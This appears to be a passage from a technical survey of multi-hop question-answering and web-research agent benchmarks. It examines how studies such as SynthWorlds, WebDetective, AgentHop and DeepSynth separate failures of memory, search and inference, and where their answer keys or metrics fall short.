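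For each long question, You and colleagues recorded the longest version that the model answered correctly. On the four-hop chained questions, this averaged 2.4 hops for GPT-5 and 1.0 for GPT-4o. The measure shows roughly where a chain breaks, but it ignores any shorter versions that the model got wrong. It therefore misses cases where the model answers the three-hop version correctly but not the two-hop version, which suggests a shortcut.

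They also counted the steps each agent took. On four-hop chained questions, GPT-5 averaged 4.5 steps when it was right and 8.3 when it was wrong, while DeepSeek-R1 averaged 4.2 when right and 2.8 when wrong. When they failed, GPT-5 tended to take extra steps and DeepSeek-R1 tended to stop early, which would call for different fixes. But the counts don't show that taking the right number of steps causes success, since a question whose answer is hard to find would also lead to more steps.

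A diagnosis also depends on the question being clear. You and colleagues trace most failures to a bad initial plan, and their example is a question about a kicker for the 2009 UCLA Bruins football team. It asks about the trading area around the home city of "the professional football team that faced the player", then adds a clause about a field goal and a "sixth career game-winner". The intended second step is to find the opponent in the game where he kicked his sixth game-winner, but the agent looked for the first professional team he faced. A human reader could easily make the same mistake, so the question's wording may have caused the failure.

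### Teaching a model to combine known steps

If a model knows the steps but cannot combine them, training it to combine them might help. Jiang and colleagues found in 2022 that models trained only on single-hop questions did poorly on multi-hop ones, and that training on sub-questions joined together improved their performance. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), Shin, Chen and colleagues tested whether a model could generate such training data for itself.

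The researchers first trained three sizes of Qwen3.5 on single-hop questions from MuSiQue. Each model then answered the sub-questions of a longer question in order, with each answer inserted into the next sub-question. The researchers trained the model on the full question, using its last answer as the correct one, and repeated the process with two, three and four hops. At test time, the model had the passages but no sub-questions.

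Accuracy on the full questions rose for all three model sizes, but models that trained on their own direct answers to those questions improved little. Accuracy on four-hop questions rose before the models had trained on any, which suggests that they learned something that carries over to longer chains. However, MuSiQue questions still have some shortcuts, so the higher scores could partly reflect better use of them.

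Wrong steps limited the gains. In the first round, the composed answers were right only 45% of the time for the smallest model and 65% for the largest. Accuracy on single steps also mattered in a simpler task, finding a route through a grid of connected rooms. A model that solved single rooms 99.4% of the time ended up averaging 80.9% accuracy on grids of 2 to 13 rooms, while one that started at 79.9% on single rooms reached only 19.4%.

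The model also has to practise combining the particular steps it will need. Shin and colleagues trained a model to write single computer commands, then to chain them. It reached 88% accuracy on chains of commands that had appeared in the combined training examples, but only 46% when none of the commands had, although it had trained on each of them separately. A model's score on single steps therefore does not reliably predict how well it will combine them.

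### Editing the passages

A model that remembers every answer could pass all of these checks without reading a text.

The simplest remedy is to edit the text. For *CofCA*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024) took 300 Wikipedia passages, had a language model replace names and other key phrases, and then translated the passages into Chinese and back to change the wording. A passage about an Argentine footballer might become one about a basketball coach called Alice Brown. GPT-4 wrote a two-hop, a three-hop and a four-hop question for each new passage, with sub-questions, and people checked them.

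GPT-4 had an F1 of 82.3 on 300 ordinary HotpotQA questions and 62.8 on the two-hop CofCA questions. This 20-point drop overstates the effect of memory because the two sets contain different questions about different passages. Wu and colleagues also ran a closer comparison, in which they edited 300 passages from HotpotQA and used only two-hop questions:

| Model | Original passages, F1 | Names and phrases replaced | Replaced and reworded |
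|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 78.6 | 70.5 | 67.3 |
| o1-preview | 86.9 | 78.4 | 74.7 |

After the rewording, the total drop is 11 or 12 points. The last three or four points are unlikely to come from memory, because the names had already changed and the model had little left to remember. Translation may have made the passages less clear or introduced mistakes. The comparison keeps the source passages and the number of hops the same, but not the wording.

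Edited passages can also contradict each other. *PhantomWiki* (Gong, Stankevičiūtė et al., 2025) gives the example of moving Mozart's birth to 2025. Beethoven's article would then need editing too, because it may mention that the two composers might have met in 1787. Otherwise, a question that draws on both articles could have no consistent answer.

### Two worlds with the same structure

Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025), in *SynthWorlds*, avoid these problems by writing the same documents twice, once with real names and once with invented ones:

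1. Take a connected set of facts from Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia.
2. Replace every name with an invented one of the same type. Geoffrey Hinton becomes Caleb Ardent, and Toronto becomes Metrovale.
3. Keep related names consistent, so that the University of Toronto becomes the University of Metrovale. Dates change too.
4. Have a language model write documents from the renamed facts.
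5. Put the real names back to make the second version.

The result is two sets of documents with the same sentences, links and facts. Each set has more than 6,000 documents and 1,200 multi-hop questions. One question asks who Ryan Reynolds's birth city is named after, and the answer is George Vancouver. The invented world's version asks about Derek Veylan, and the answer is Altheon Metronis.

Only the names and dates differ between the real and invented worlds, so Gu, Bhat and colleagues can measure how much a model gains from memory by subtracting its invented-world score from its real-world score. They call this difference the knowledge advantage gap. Without documents, the models they tested had an F1 of about 20 on the real questions and almost zero on the invented ones.

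Letting a model search the documents once before answering raised its scores in both worlds, but the gap between them widened by 4.0 points for GPT-5-mini and 1.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. When the models could alternate between searching and reasoning, the gap was 5.2 and 10.3 points smaller, respectively, than with no documents. When they received all the needed documents along with some distractors, the gap disappeared, and in some cases the models did better in the invented world. Gu, Bhat and colleagues suggest that remembered facts had been distracting the models from the text.

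The search tool found fewer of the needed documents in the invented world, even though the documents were otherwise identical. The language model that indexed them may have handled unfamiliar names less well. The names therefore made searching harder, at least with this tool, but reasoning over the documents was no harder than before. This makes it harder to blame a low score with invented names on weak reasoning. Similarly, invented names alone lowered the newest models' scores by only about two points on Tao and colleagues' rewritten MuSiQue questions.

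The models tested in CofCA lost more than that when given the passages. They were older, so they may have depended more on memory, but the editing may also have made the questions harder.

Memory can also show up in what a model writes. In a second task, an agent had to get from one page to another by following links. When GPT-5-mini worked in the real world and saw only the links, 48% of its steps mentioned something it had not yet come across, such as that Ghent is in Belgium. Showing it the full pages reduced this to 35%. In the invented world, the rate was zero.

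Renaming doesn't remove general knowledge. A model can still assume that a hospital has doctors or that a parent's parent is a grandparent, and Gu, Bhat and colleagues deliberately keep such knowledge usable because reasoning depends on it. But on a question about rules, general knowledge can be a shortcut. Renaming the town and the applicant in the travel-pass example wouldn't stop a model from guessing that free passes start at some age in the sixties.

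### Generating a world from scratch

PhantomWiki's content is entirely fictional. For each evaluation, a program invents a new population with family trees, friendships, dates of birth, jobs and hobbies, then writes a short article about each person from fixed templates, with sentences such as "The job of David is a farmer." Gong and colleagues tried having a language model write the articles, but it introduced factual errors. The templated text is accurate but much plainer than a real encyclopedia, and Gu, Bhat and colleagues criticise this kind of template as too simple to test reasoning in realistic settings.

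Grammar rules generate the questions, and a program in the logic language Prolog finds all the correct answers. One question asks for the nephew of the friend of the person whose hobby is birdwatching. The articles state only close relationships, such as siblings and sons, so a reader has to work out that a nephew is a sibling's son. Finding a nephew takes two steps, and a second cousin takes five.

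Researchers can make searching harder by adding people while keeping the question types the same, or they can keep the population the same and ask questions that take more steps. In tests with populations of 50 to 10,000, Llama-3.3-70B's F1 fell sharply as both the number of steps and the number of articles grew. These results show what a model can do without memory, but not how much memory would have helped, because there is no version with real names.

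The score also depends on the software around the model. In *Deep Reasoning in General Purpose Agents via Structured Meta-Cognition*, the same Llama model scored between 0.16 and 0.51 out of 1 on PhantomWiki with five agent programs. The best of these broke each task into small pieces, guided by examples that the researchers had written for each benchmark. With the smaller model Qwen3-32B, agents often tried to answer PhantomWiki and SynthWorlds questions in one or two hops and gave up when that failed. Others made up people or search results. Using invented names in a benchmark doesn't stop agents from making up answers, but it makes those answers easy to spot, because a name that appears in none of the articles can't have come from the text.

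### Both checks at once

CofCA's two-hop questions include sub-questions and edited passages, so they allow both checks together. The table uses exact matching to sort the results into the same four outcomes as before.

| Model | Steps right, full answer right | Steps right, full answer wrong | A step wrong, full answer right | A step wrong, full answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 13.3% | 9.3% | 17.7% | 59.7% |
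| GPT-4 | 36.3% | 12.3% | 8.0% | 43.3% |
| o1-preview | 45.2% | 9.8% | 8.9% | 36.1% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that right answers with wrong intermediate steps inflate the models' scores. This is true of GPT-3.5, for which 57% of right answers included a wrong step, but the share was only 18% for GPT-4 and 16% for o1-preview. When the two newer models failed, they had usually got a step wrong. Their compositionality gaps were 25% and 18% respectively, compared with 41% for GPT-3.5.

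Without the edited passages, a researcher could not tell whether GPT-4 had read the right steps in the text or remembered them. The sub-questions identify the 8.0% of cases with a right answer and a wrong step, which would otherwise have counted as successes. Some of these cases may still be successes, since exact matching can mark a correct step as wrong and a question may have a second valid route to its answer. A researcher can find and read these cases, which would not be possible with only a single score for the whole benchmark.

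## Separating failures of search from failures of inference

Most of the tests described so far give the system the text it needs. A system that must search for its own evidence can also fail by never finding the right page, and the resulting wrong answer looks the same as one caused by a bad inference. Researchers try to separate the two causes by recording which pages the system opened, or by giving it the evidence and asking again. The wording of the questions also matters, since some are hard only because the evidence is difficult to find.

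### Questions written backwards from the answer

BrowseComp, a 2025 set of 1,266 questions for agents that browse the web, is a widely used example. Its questions are inverted, meaning that the writer starts with the answer (a person, an article or an event), collects facts about it, and describes it through those facts in terms too vague for a search engine to match. The answer is hard to find but easy to check, because anyone who has it can look up whether it fits each clue.

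*Demystifying Deep Search* (2025), which introduces a competing benchmark, illustrates the style with a question about a radio presenter at the Australian station 5AA. He used to be a footballer, and he is at least 20 years older than his wife, who was a Labor candidate in 2007. An agent could solve it as follows:

1. List the presenters at 5AA.
2. Keep those who used to be footballers.
3. Look up whom each of them married, and keep those whose wife was a Labor candidate in 2007.
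4. Look up the couple's birth years and subtract.

The answer is Graham Cornes. The only calculation is a subtraction. The agent can check the clues in any order, except in the third step, which needs a husband's name to find the wife. This is fact aggregation, in the same form as the question about the Pittsburgh Pirates player nicknamed "The Cobra". The hard part is finding a short, complete list of candidates. Starting from the Labor candidates of 2007 might be quicker because election records list them all.

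Working backwards also risks an incomplete answer key, because the writer knows that Graham Cornes fits every clue but can't easily rule out that somebody else does too.

*Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) examines where agents fail on such questions. Two agents, one using GPT-5-mini and one using the open model MiroThinker-30B, each attempted 100 BrowseComp questions, and GPT-5 labelled their errors. The agents answered 15% and 17% correctly. The most common error was poor search queries, in 41 and 47 of the runs. Overlooking useful evidence the agent had already found was much rarer, in 2 and 12 runs. These results suggest that BrowseComp mainly tests search. However, none of the five error labels covered a wrong inference from evidence the agent had noticed, so the analysis could not count such errors.

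Newer models have nearly solved BrowseComp. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 91.5% for the new model, 90.8% for Claude Opus 5 and 90.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 77.9%, according to Steel.dev's public list of results. Teams of agents do slightly better. Four copies of GPT-5.6 Sol working in parallel reached 92.2%, and a multi-agent version of Claude Mythos 5 reached 93.3%.

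As on PhantomWiki, the software around a model affects its score. On Steel.dev's list, Qwen3.5-397B scores 78.6% with one method of managing the text it collects and 69.0% with another. A ten-point gap between two systems may therefore have nothing to do with how well their models reason.

### Longer chains or better disguises

A question writer can make an inverted question harder by adding steps or by making the clues vaguer. Wu, He and colleagues (2026) did both at once in *DeepResearch-9K*, using language models to produce 9,000 questions at three levels of difficulty, starting from names in HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue. They then tested Tongyi-DeepResearch-30B, an open model trained for web research.

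| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | One thing and three of its attributes | A chain of three things | A chain of five or six, with no page covering more than two neighbours |
| Disguise | Synonyms, such as "the capital of China" for Beijing | No names, dates or places for one or two key things | No names, exact dates or exact places anywhere |
| Average number of searches | 4.3 | 10.7 | 20.2 |
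| Correct answers | 72.5% | 71.3% | 23.7% |

Accuracy hardly changed between the first two levels, although the agent searched more than twice as often, but it fell by almost 48 points between Levels 2 and 3. At Level 3, the chain was about twice as long, the whole question was disguised instead of one or two things in it, and the wording was a dense paragraph of nested clauses. Wu and colleagues did not test these changes separately, so their results can't show which one caused the fall.

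The answer is uncertain, but we can estimate it roughly by assuming that the agent succeeds at each link of a chain with the same probability. Level 2 has two links, so 71.3% overall implies about 84.5% per link. Over five links, that gives 0.845⁵, or about 43%. On this assumption, length explains about 28 of the 48 points, and the disguise and wording explain the other 20.

But the agent also missed 27.5% of the Level 1 questions, which have no chain, so most of its misses at Level 2 may have some other cause, such as faulty questions. If so, each extra link lowers accuracy very little, and most of the drop comes from the disguise or the wording.

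Disguising a question can also introduce errors. The sample question in *DeepResearch-9K* leads from Moses to Mount Sinai, then to the monastery at its foot and to the Codex Sinaiticus, an early biblical manuscript found there. It asks for the library that holds parts of the manuscript in a city that was "once divided during the Cold War". The reference answer is Leipzig University Library, but the divided city was Berlin, and Leipzig was entirely in East Germany. The agent accepted Leipzig and got the question right, while a more careful reader might have rejected the expected answer. Anyone who recognises the manuscript can also skip the earlier steps in the chain.

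Wu and colleagues put the 3,974 questions that the agent got wrong into a separate set of hard questions. This selects for difficulty, but also for questions with false clues, since the agent is likely to get those wrong.

Two more sets of questions would help determine the cause, one with long chains and plain names and the other with short chains and fully disguised names. Writers who first express a question as a formal query can vary chain length and disguise independently.

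### Hints in the wording

*Demystifying Deep Search* makes a different objection, that the wording of these questions gives away part of the solution. It distinguishes two kinds of hint. A path hint states each step, as in "Who is the husband of the stepmother of the brother of Kane Cornes?" The reader only has to look up the brother, the stepmother and the husband in turn. A specification hint lists attributes that together fit only one person, as in the question about the radio presenter. The reader isn't told which steps to take but can check candidates against the list.

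By this standard, every MuSiQue question contains a path hint, because MuSiQue builds each question by merging a series of sub-questions. A correct answer shows that a model can follow a chain, but not that it could have worked out which chain to follow.

The benchmark in *Demystifying Deep Search*, called WebDetective, has 200 questions without either kind of hint. The version of the example without hints is "Who is the father of Kane Cornes?" The construction works as follows:

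1. Take a question that a single link between two Wikipedia pages can answer, and remove that link.
2. Find the shortest remaining path of links from the starting page to the answer. From Kane Cornes, it goes to his brother Chad, Chad's stepmother Nicole, and her husband Graham.
3. Collect the sentence behind each link.
4. Keep the question only if a language model cannot answer it from memory, can answer it with all the sentences, and fails when any one of them is missing.
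5. Have people check that the reasoning is sound and the wording contains no hints.

The agent then searches a modified copy of Wikipedia. Each name on the path stays hidden until the agent opens the page before it, so Nicole Cornes appears only after the agent opens Chad's page. This prevents the agent from searching for a likely answer directly or finding it by chance on an unrelated page.

These questions require some inference, because no page the agent can see states who Kane's father is. The agent has to work it out from the family relations, and its conclusion would be wrong if Kane and Chad shared only a mother. But most of the difficulty is probably in finding the right pages. An agent that finds no father on Kane's page has no particular reason to try his brother's stepmother's page, and a person using the real Wikipedia would never need to.

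### Scoring search, synthesis and refusal

WebDetective also replaces the single score with several. It first determines whether the agent had enough evidence. It checks which pages on the reference path the agent opened, then tests whether the model knew the missing links by asking it to complete sentences such as "Kane Cornes has brother ___". An agent that took a different route also passes if a second model can answer the question from the pages the agent visited. The search score adds credit for agents that reached the right answer in no more steps than the reference path.

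The generation score then measures what the agent did with its evidence. It averages two F1 scores, one for answering correctly when the evidence is sufficient and one for declining to answer when it is not, and multiplies the result by the share of questions for which the agent had enough evidence. Both F1 scores are like the one for word overlap but count questions instead of words.

The researchers tested 25 models from 2025. The table shows four of the stronger ones.

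| Model | Had enough evidence | Search score | Generation score | Refusal F1 | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-Pro | 71.0% | 78.0 | 20.9 | 9.4 | 56.0% |
| GPT-5 | 79.0% | 80.0 | 23.2 | 8.9 | 50.5% |
| Grok 4 | 74.0% | 77.5 | 34.7 | 37.6 | 50.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.0% | 76.5 | 28.5 | 28.6 | 44.5% |

o3-Pro had the best pass rate, at 56%. *Demystifying Deep Search* concludes from the gap between the search and generation scores that synthesis is a bottleneck. The gap overstates the problem because the two scores are on different scales. GPT-5's F1 was 49.6 for using its evidence and 8.9 for refusing, and multiplying their average of 29.2 by 0.79 gives a generation score of about 23. If GPT-5 had used its evidence perfectly but refused no better, its generation score would have been 43. Much of the gap between its search score of 80 and its generation score of 23 therefore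 comes from refusing too rarely.

Comparing the first and last columns is more informative. GPT-5 had enough evidence for 79.0% of the questions and answered 50.5% correctly, so it failed on at least 28.5% of the questions despite having enough evidence. For o3-Pro, the figure is at least 15%. The true figures are higher if these models also answered some questions correctly without enough evidence. The open model GPT-OSS-120B did so, since it answered 24% correctly but had enough evidence for only 16%.

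Some of these are not failures of inference. An agent can count as having enough evidence because its model can recall a missing fact when asked directly, yet the agent may not recall that fact during the search. By the researchers' measure, failing to use facts that the model could recall was about ten percentage points more common, on average, than being misled by irrelevant pages.

### Handing over the evidence

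A researcher can remove search from the test by giving the model oracle evidence, the complete set of sources it needs. *Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox* tests models on the same questions with different amounts of help. Doctoral students wrote each question from a recent theoretical paper and listed the concepts needed to answer it, such as theorems and formulas. They collected documents that contain these concepts, as well as distractor documents on the same topic that do not. No document contains the answer, so a model has to derive it.

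| What the model received with the question | Average accuracy of 14 models |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 55.9% |
| Relevant documents and distractors | 51.2% |
| Relevant documents only | 62.9% |
| The list of needed concepts | 75.4% |

In the bottom row of the table, where every concept was supplied, the models still got 24.6% of the questions wrong, and search can't explain those errors. Accuracy fell by another 12.5 points when the models had to find the concepts in the relevant documents, and by 11.7 more when distractors were added. GPT-5.2, the strongest model, followed this pattern only in part. Distractors barely changed its score (71.1% with them, 71.4% without), but it gained 12 points from the list of concepts.

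The source of the 12.5-point gain is less clear. A list of concepts gives the model the content of the documents, but it also identifies which theorems matter, which a researcher would normally have to work out. Some of the gain may come from having that part of the reasoning done in advance. The researchers also cut the middle out of long texts, with a default limit of 30,000 characters, so some models may never have received the passage they needed.

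The high score without evidence is surprising because the students had screened the questions to prevent it. They kept a question only if a test model failed it three times without the concepts, and both succeeded and failed at least once with them. The screening used models such as DeepSeek-R1, and the 14 models tested later could often still answer without the concepts, as happened with MuSiQue.

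Many models scored lower when documents were added to the question. Gemini 3 Pro scored 64.2% with the question alone but 53.7% with the relevant documents and distractors. The researchers suggest that the documents interrupted reasoning that would have worked, and that the models did not replace it with sound reasoning based on the text. Whatever the cause, a low score with documents doesn't always mean that a model is unable to reach the answer.

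### Runs that opened every page

Researchers can also let the system search as usual and then look only at the runs in which it found all the evidence. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *WebAggregator* with 159 human-checked questions, each with a list of reference pages. The questions require some operation on the evidence after the search, such as filtering a list or calculating a standard deviation.

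Claude 3.7 Sonnet opened all the reference pages in 38 runs and answered 42.1% of those questions correctly, compared with 28.3% overall. GPT-4.1 opened them all in 30 runs and answered 33.3% correctly, compared with 25.8% overall. Wang and colleagues conclude that reasoning over the evidence, not retrieval, limits how well such agents perform.

Their numbers support a weaker claim. Assuming that the 38 runs belong to the same set of 159, Claude's results work out as follows:

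| | Correct | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened every reference page | 16 | 22 | 38 |
| Missed at least one | 29 | 92 | 121 |
| All runs | 45 | 114 | 159 |

Claude had opened every reference page in only 22 of its 114 failed runs (19%), and GPT-4.1 in 20 of 118. Opening the right pages is often not enough, since more than half of the runs that opened them all still failed. But the results don't show that reasoning was the main obstacle, because Claude never opened all the pages in three quarters of the runs.

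Claude gave 29 of its 45 right answers without opening every reference page (second row). It may have found the same facts elsewhere, remembered them or guessed, so a list of reference pages is an imperfect record of what an agent needs.

An agent can also open a page without reading the relevant part. Wang and colleagues examined 50 failures from runs that had retrieved all the references. They found flawed reasoning and numbers rounded too early, but also malformed tool calls and agents that ran out of room for text. They don't report how common each problem was, so even the 22 failures can't all count as failures of inference.

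### Splitting a score into evidence found and evidence used

*AgentHop* (Park, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to a larger set of 1,011 multiple-choice questions about computer science papers. An agent starts from one paper and follows citations to find the one or two papers that contain the answer, among an average of about 311 papers. It can read at most six sections.

Two measures describe each agent. Recall is the share of questions for which the agent opened at least one section of every needed paper. The conversion rate is the share of those questions that it then answered correctly. Together with the questions for which the agent did not find everything, they make up the whole score:

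accuracy = recall × conversion rate + (1 − recall) × accuracy without all the evidence

The published rates for one-paper and two-paper questions imply that Claude Opus 4.6 found all the needed papers for 840 of the 1,011 questions, a recall of 83.1%. It answered 726 of those correctly, a conversion rate of 86.4%. It gave 784 right answers in total, so the other 58 came from the remaining 171 questions, 33.9% of which it answered correctly. The formula then gives 0.831 × 0.864 + 0.169 × 0.339 = 0.775, which matches its reported accuracy.

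The same calculation for other models gives:

| Model | Found all needed papers | Right when it did | Right when it did not | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 82% | 96% | 57% | 89.1% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 73% | 90% | 63% | 82.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83% | 86% | 34% | 77.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71% | 92% | 39% | 76.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 58% | 82% | 42% | 64.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 68% | 57% | 16% | 44.1% |

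Opus and Sonnet are within a point of each other in accuracy but fail in different ways. Opus had found every paper in 114 of its 227 wrong answers, compared with only 58 of 237 for Sonnet. Better search would therefore help Sonnet more, while Opus would gain about as much from using its evidence better as from better search. Kimi K2.5 found the papers more often than Gemma 4 31B but made much worse use of them.

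The conversion rates can't be compared directly, however, because each model's rate covers a different set of questions. A model that finds only the easier papers may have a high conversion rate because the questions about them are easier too. Park and colleagues also compared pairs of models on questions for which both had found the evidence. On two-paper questions, Gemini was clearly better than Sonnet, but the tests could not rank the models in the middle of the range, so Sonnet's apparent advantage over Opus may not be real.

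Recall is also a generous measure, since opening any section of a paper counts. Park and colleagues report a stricter version that requires opening the section with the evidence, which lowers Opus's recall on two-paper questions from 77.7% to 63.9%. In some cases counted as evidence found but not used, the agent had read the wrong part of the paper.

### Guessed answers and ready-made evidence

The fourth column of the table shows how accurate agents were when they had not opened every needed paper. Gemini was right 57% of the time in these cases, whereas random guessing among four options would give 25%. GPT-5.3 Codex scored 48.6% on the whole benchmark with no tools, so it must have known many of the answers or ruled out the wrong options.

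This affects the other columns too. An agent that already suspects the answer can open the paper to confirm it, and the run then counts as evidence found and used, even though the answer didn't come from that evidence. Inverted questions make this easy. An agent might remember that Graham Cornes is a former footballer who married a politician, then search for his name to check the clues. The pages it opens would look the same as those of an agent that had worked through a list of presenters, apart from their order. Only changing the facts or names, as in the previous section, can rule this out.

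Supplying the evidence has the opposite weakness, because it removes part of the task. In the example of Ana Lind's travel pass, the main difficulty is realising that an exception might exist and looking for it. If a test supplies only the policy, the staff circular and the personnel record, a model can treat all three as relevant and only has to apply the exception. It could do this perfectly and still miss the circular when it has to find the documents itself.

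That mistake would then count as a search failure, although faulty reasoning about what the policy might leave out would have caused it. The same problem arises in any chained lookup. An agent that misreads the first document will search for the wrong thing next and never open the second, which lowers its recall instead of its conversion rate. The split between evidence found and evidence used shows the stage at which a run failed, but the error may have begun earlier.

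A partial remedy is to give the model the needed documents mixed with plausible but unneeded ones, as *Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox* does in its setting with distractors. For the travel pass, the distractors could be circulars about parking permits, uniform allowances and a neighbouring town's travel passes. The model would not have to search, but it would still have to recognise which circular changes the answer.

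## Questions whose answer no source states

A system cannot copy an answer that no source states. Several benchmarks use questions with unstated answers to block the simplest shortcuts, because the system has to collect facts and then work out the answer, which is usually a number. Both fact aggregation and logical synthesis can produce such answers, so a worked-out answer alone is not evidence of synthesis. Dividing a city's population by its area is a much smaller step than noticing that an exception lowers an age limit, even though both give a number that no document contains.

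### An extra step on older questions

*MoreHopQA* (2024) takes questions from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue and adds a step of arithmetic, commonsense or symbolic reasoning, or a mixture of these. People checked all 1,118 items. An invented example is "How many letters are in the name of the city where the director of *Jaws* was born?" The answer is ten, which no article on Spielberg gives. But the extra step does not change the original question, so a model can still use any shortcut that leads to "Cincinnati".

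Each item comes with the original question and its sub-questions. The five models in the 2024 tests did well on the original questions but struggled with the extended questions. The rate of perfect reasoning, which also required correct answers to every sub-question, was 38.7% for GPT-4 and 33.4% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.

Conversely, a source can state an answer that still takes some calculation to pick out. Mavi and colleagues give the example of asking who was president of the United States in 1994, with the text "Bill Clinton: 1993-2001". The text contains the name, but a reader has to work out that 1994 falls between the two dates.

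FRAMES, another benchmark from this earlier stage, was designed to test fact-finding, retrieval and reasoning together. However, *DRBENCHER* (Lee, Fernandez Astudillo and Florian, 2026) groups it with benchmarks that test retrieval without requiring computation.

### Identify, look up, calculate

Their own benchmark, DRBencher, requires both. A program generates the questions, starting from the answer:

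1. Choose something with numerical properties from Wikidata, such as Mount Fuji.
2. Choose a formula that suits it, such as the one for air pressure at a given height, and compute the answer from the Wikidata figures.
3. Have a language model collect at least three facts about the mountain, check them against Wikipedia, and write a question that describes it without naming it.
4. Discard the question if it gives away the name or the answer, or if the description is ambiguous.
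5. Discard it if the same language model gets it right in at least half of ten attempts, either from memory or with a browser and a code interpreter.

The reader has to recognise Mount Fuji from the clues, find its height and put the height into the formula. Seven annotators reviewed the 354 resulting questions, and one of the researchers settled the disagreements. In the end, 268 questions (76%) were judged valid. Of the 86 faulty questions, 30 relied on wrong or outdated database entries, 24 had ambiguous descriptions, and 19 contained something the language model had made up. The last filter may have raised the share of such errors, and the selection of hard questions in DeepResearch-9K may have done the same.

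Claude Opus 4.6 did best on the valid questions. It identified the unnamed thing 86.1% of the time but gave the right number only 20.1% of the time. Lee and colleagues traced 64% of its failures to wrong property values and 15% to calculation errors. GPT-5.2 made no confirmed calculation errors.

These results provide little evidence about search ability, because the settings for this test list no browser or other tools. The models were recalling figures such as a company's reported revenue, and most answers had to be within 2% of the reference. A score of 20% on a benchmark meant for browsing agents therefore mainly measures how exactly a model recalls numbers. This could also explain why accuracy fell from 18.8% on questions about one property of one thing to 7.4% on questions about two or more things, since each extra figure is another chance for error.

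### Statistics from official data

Paul and colleagues had sixteen experts write the questions for DeepSynth. The experts collected official data sources and proposed a hypothesis for each, such as a linear relationship between air quality and pneumonia deaths across UK regions. They analysed the data and wrote a question based on what they found. A second person answered each question independently, and the researchers kept it only if the two answers were identical. This left 120 tasks, which took about five and a half hours each to write.

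One task is to count the months with negative net migration to New Zealand in each year from 2001 to 2020. Another is to find which ASEAN countries' exports of telecommunication and computer services were negatively correlated with the group's total GDP, and by how much.

OpenAI's o3-deep-research had the best F1 at publication, 8.97, and got three of the 120 tasks completely right. F1 here counts correct entries in the answer, such as a year with its number of months, instead of shared words. GPT-5.2-Pro, which the researchers ran on its own in February 2026, scored 8.70.

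Counting and comparing make up about a third of the operations in these tasks, followed by detecting trends, ranking and averaging. A spreadsheet can do nearly all of this once the data are in it. In a check on 40 tasks, GPT-5.2 could search the web and often identified the right database, but it could not open the spreadsheet files or read tables that a page builds with a script. It scored 4.1 on the first step, so it had almost no data to use in the later steps.

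Data access was only part of the problem. Two annotators studied 32 failures of another agent and found navigation errors in 15 and synthesis errors in 16, with some failures showing both. Giving the model o3 a list of the steps, without their results, raised its F1 from 3.29 to 12.87, so part of the difficulty is working out which steps to take.

The scoring also affects the results. In an example from Paul and colleagues, the correct answer gives 4.5 for India, 7.8 for China and 10.5 for the "U.S.". Strict scoring rejects the right number if it is labelled "United States". Paul and colleagues also used a language model as a more lenient judge, but in the same example it gives full marks to an answer with 3.6 for India, which is a fifth too low.

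Some of the wording is also ambiguous. One task asks for the "average annual change rate" of Swiss rail freight from 2008 to 2024, to one decimal place. Averaging the yearly changes and calculating the constant yearly rate that links the first year to the last are both reasonable, but they give different numbers. If traffic doubled one year and halved the next, the first method would give 25% and the second 0%. The second annotator evidently used the same method as the first, but two experts from the same project may share a convention that a model has no reason to follow.

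### Sixty-four answers at a time

*DEEPWEB-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) has 100 tasks, each requiring a table of 64 answers, with eight companies or similar entities as rows and eight questions as columns. One question asks for a published figure, four require calculations from several figures, two ask about a scenario or forecast, and one tests how the system handles conflicting or missing data.

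In a task on Chinese electric cars, one question asks how much of BYD's operating profit is exposed to the EU tariff of October 2024. The reference answer multiplies about 45,000 cars by an average price of 250,000 yuan to get 11.25 billion yuan of EU revenue. BYD's 17% tariff on that revenue would be 1.91 billion yuan, or about 7% of the group's operating profit of 26 billion yuan. The accepted range is 6% to 9%.

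Finding the inputs takes several documents, but the calculation is short. It also assumes that BYD absorbs the whole tariff and sells as many cars as before. An analyst who assumed that buyers would bear half the tariff would get less than 4%, so a wrong answer may come from a different assumption rather than a reasoning error.

GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 33.4%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 31.8%. The weakest of the nine models scored 16.8%. Xie and colleagues had annotators classify 500 failures and found that only 12% to 14% came from not finding a source. They conclude that retrieval is not the bottleneck.

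Their other results make this doubtful. The models averaged 32.8% on the column that asks only for a published figure, not far above the 26.1% on the columns that need calculation. A system that usually can't supply a published figure will also struggle to calculate from several of them. The models made only 25 to 42 tool calls per table on average, fewer than one per answer, although the limit was 200.

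One of the researchers' examples also casts doubt on the answer key. It asks for BYD's gross profit per vehicle, based on car revenue of 602 billion yuan, a gross margin of 20.2% and 4.27 million deliveries. These figures give about 28,500 yuan, but the reference answer is 38,200, with an accepted range of 35,000 to 42,000. GPT-5.5 lost marks for using the whole company's revenue of 777 billion yuan, even though that method gives about 36,800, which is inside the accepted range. At least one of the published figures must be wrong, and a reader would have to redo the calculation to notice.

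### The category-theory benchmark

*From Intent to Evidence* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) sorts its questions by the operation each one needs. It defines the operations with category theory, the mathematics of objects and the arrows between them. The benchmark has 296 questions in Chinese and English, divided into 15 tasks. The published percentages imply that 65 questions require following a chain, 102 intersecting sources, 80 ordering retrieved data and 49 rejecting a false premise.

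In a task that requires following a chain, a system might receive one sentence from an online document about shell scripts and have to say how many contributions its publisher made on the code-sharing site GitHub on 1 March 2025. It has to find the document, identify the person who posted it, and open that person's activity for the day, which shows four commits and two pull requests, so the answer is six. Liu and colleagues attribute 90% of this task's difficulty to the search. The wording may also mislead, since "publisher" could mean the training company whose course the document belongs to.

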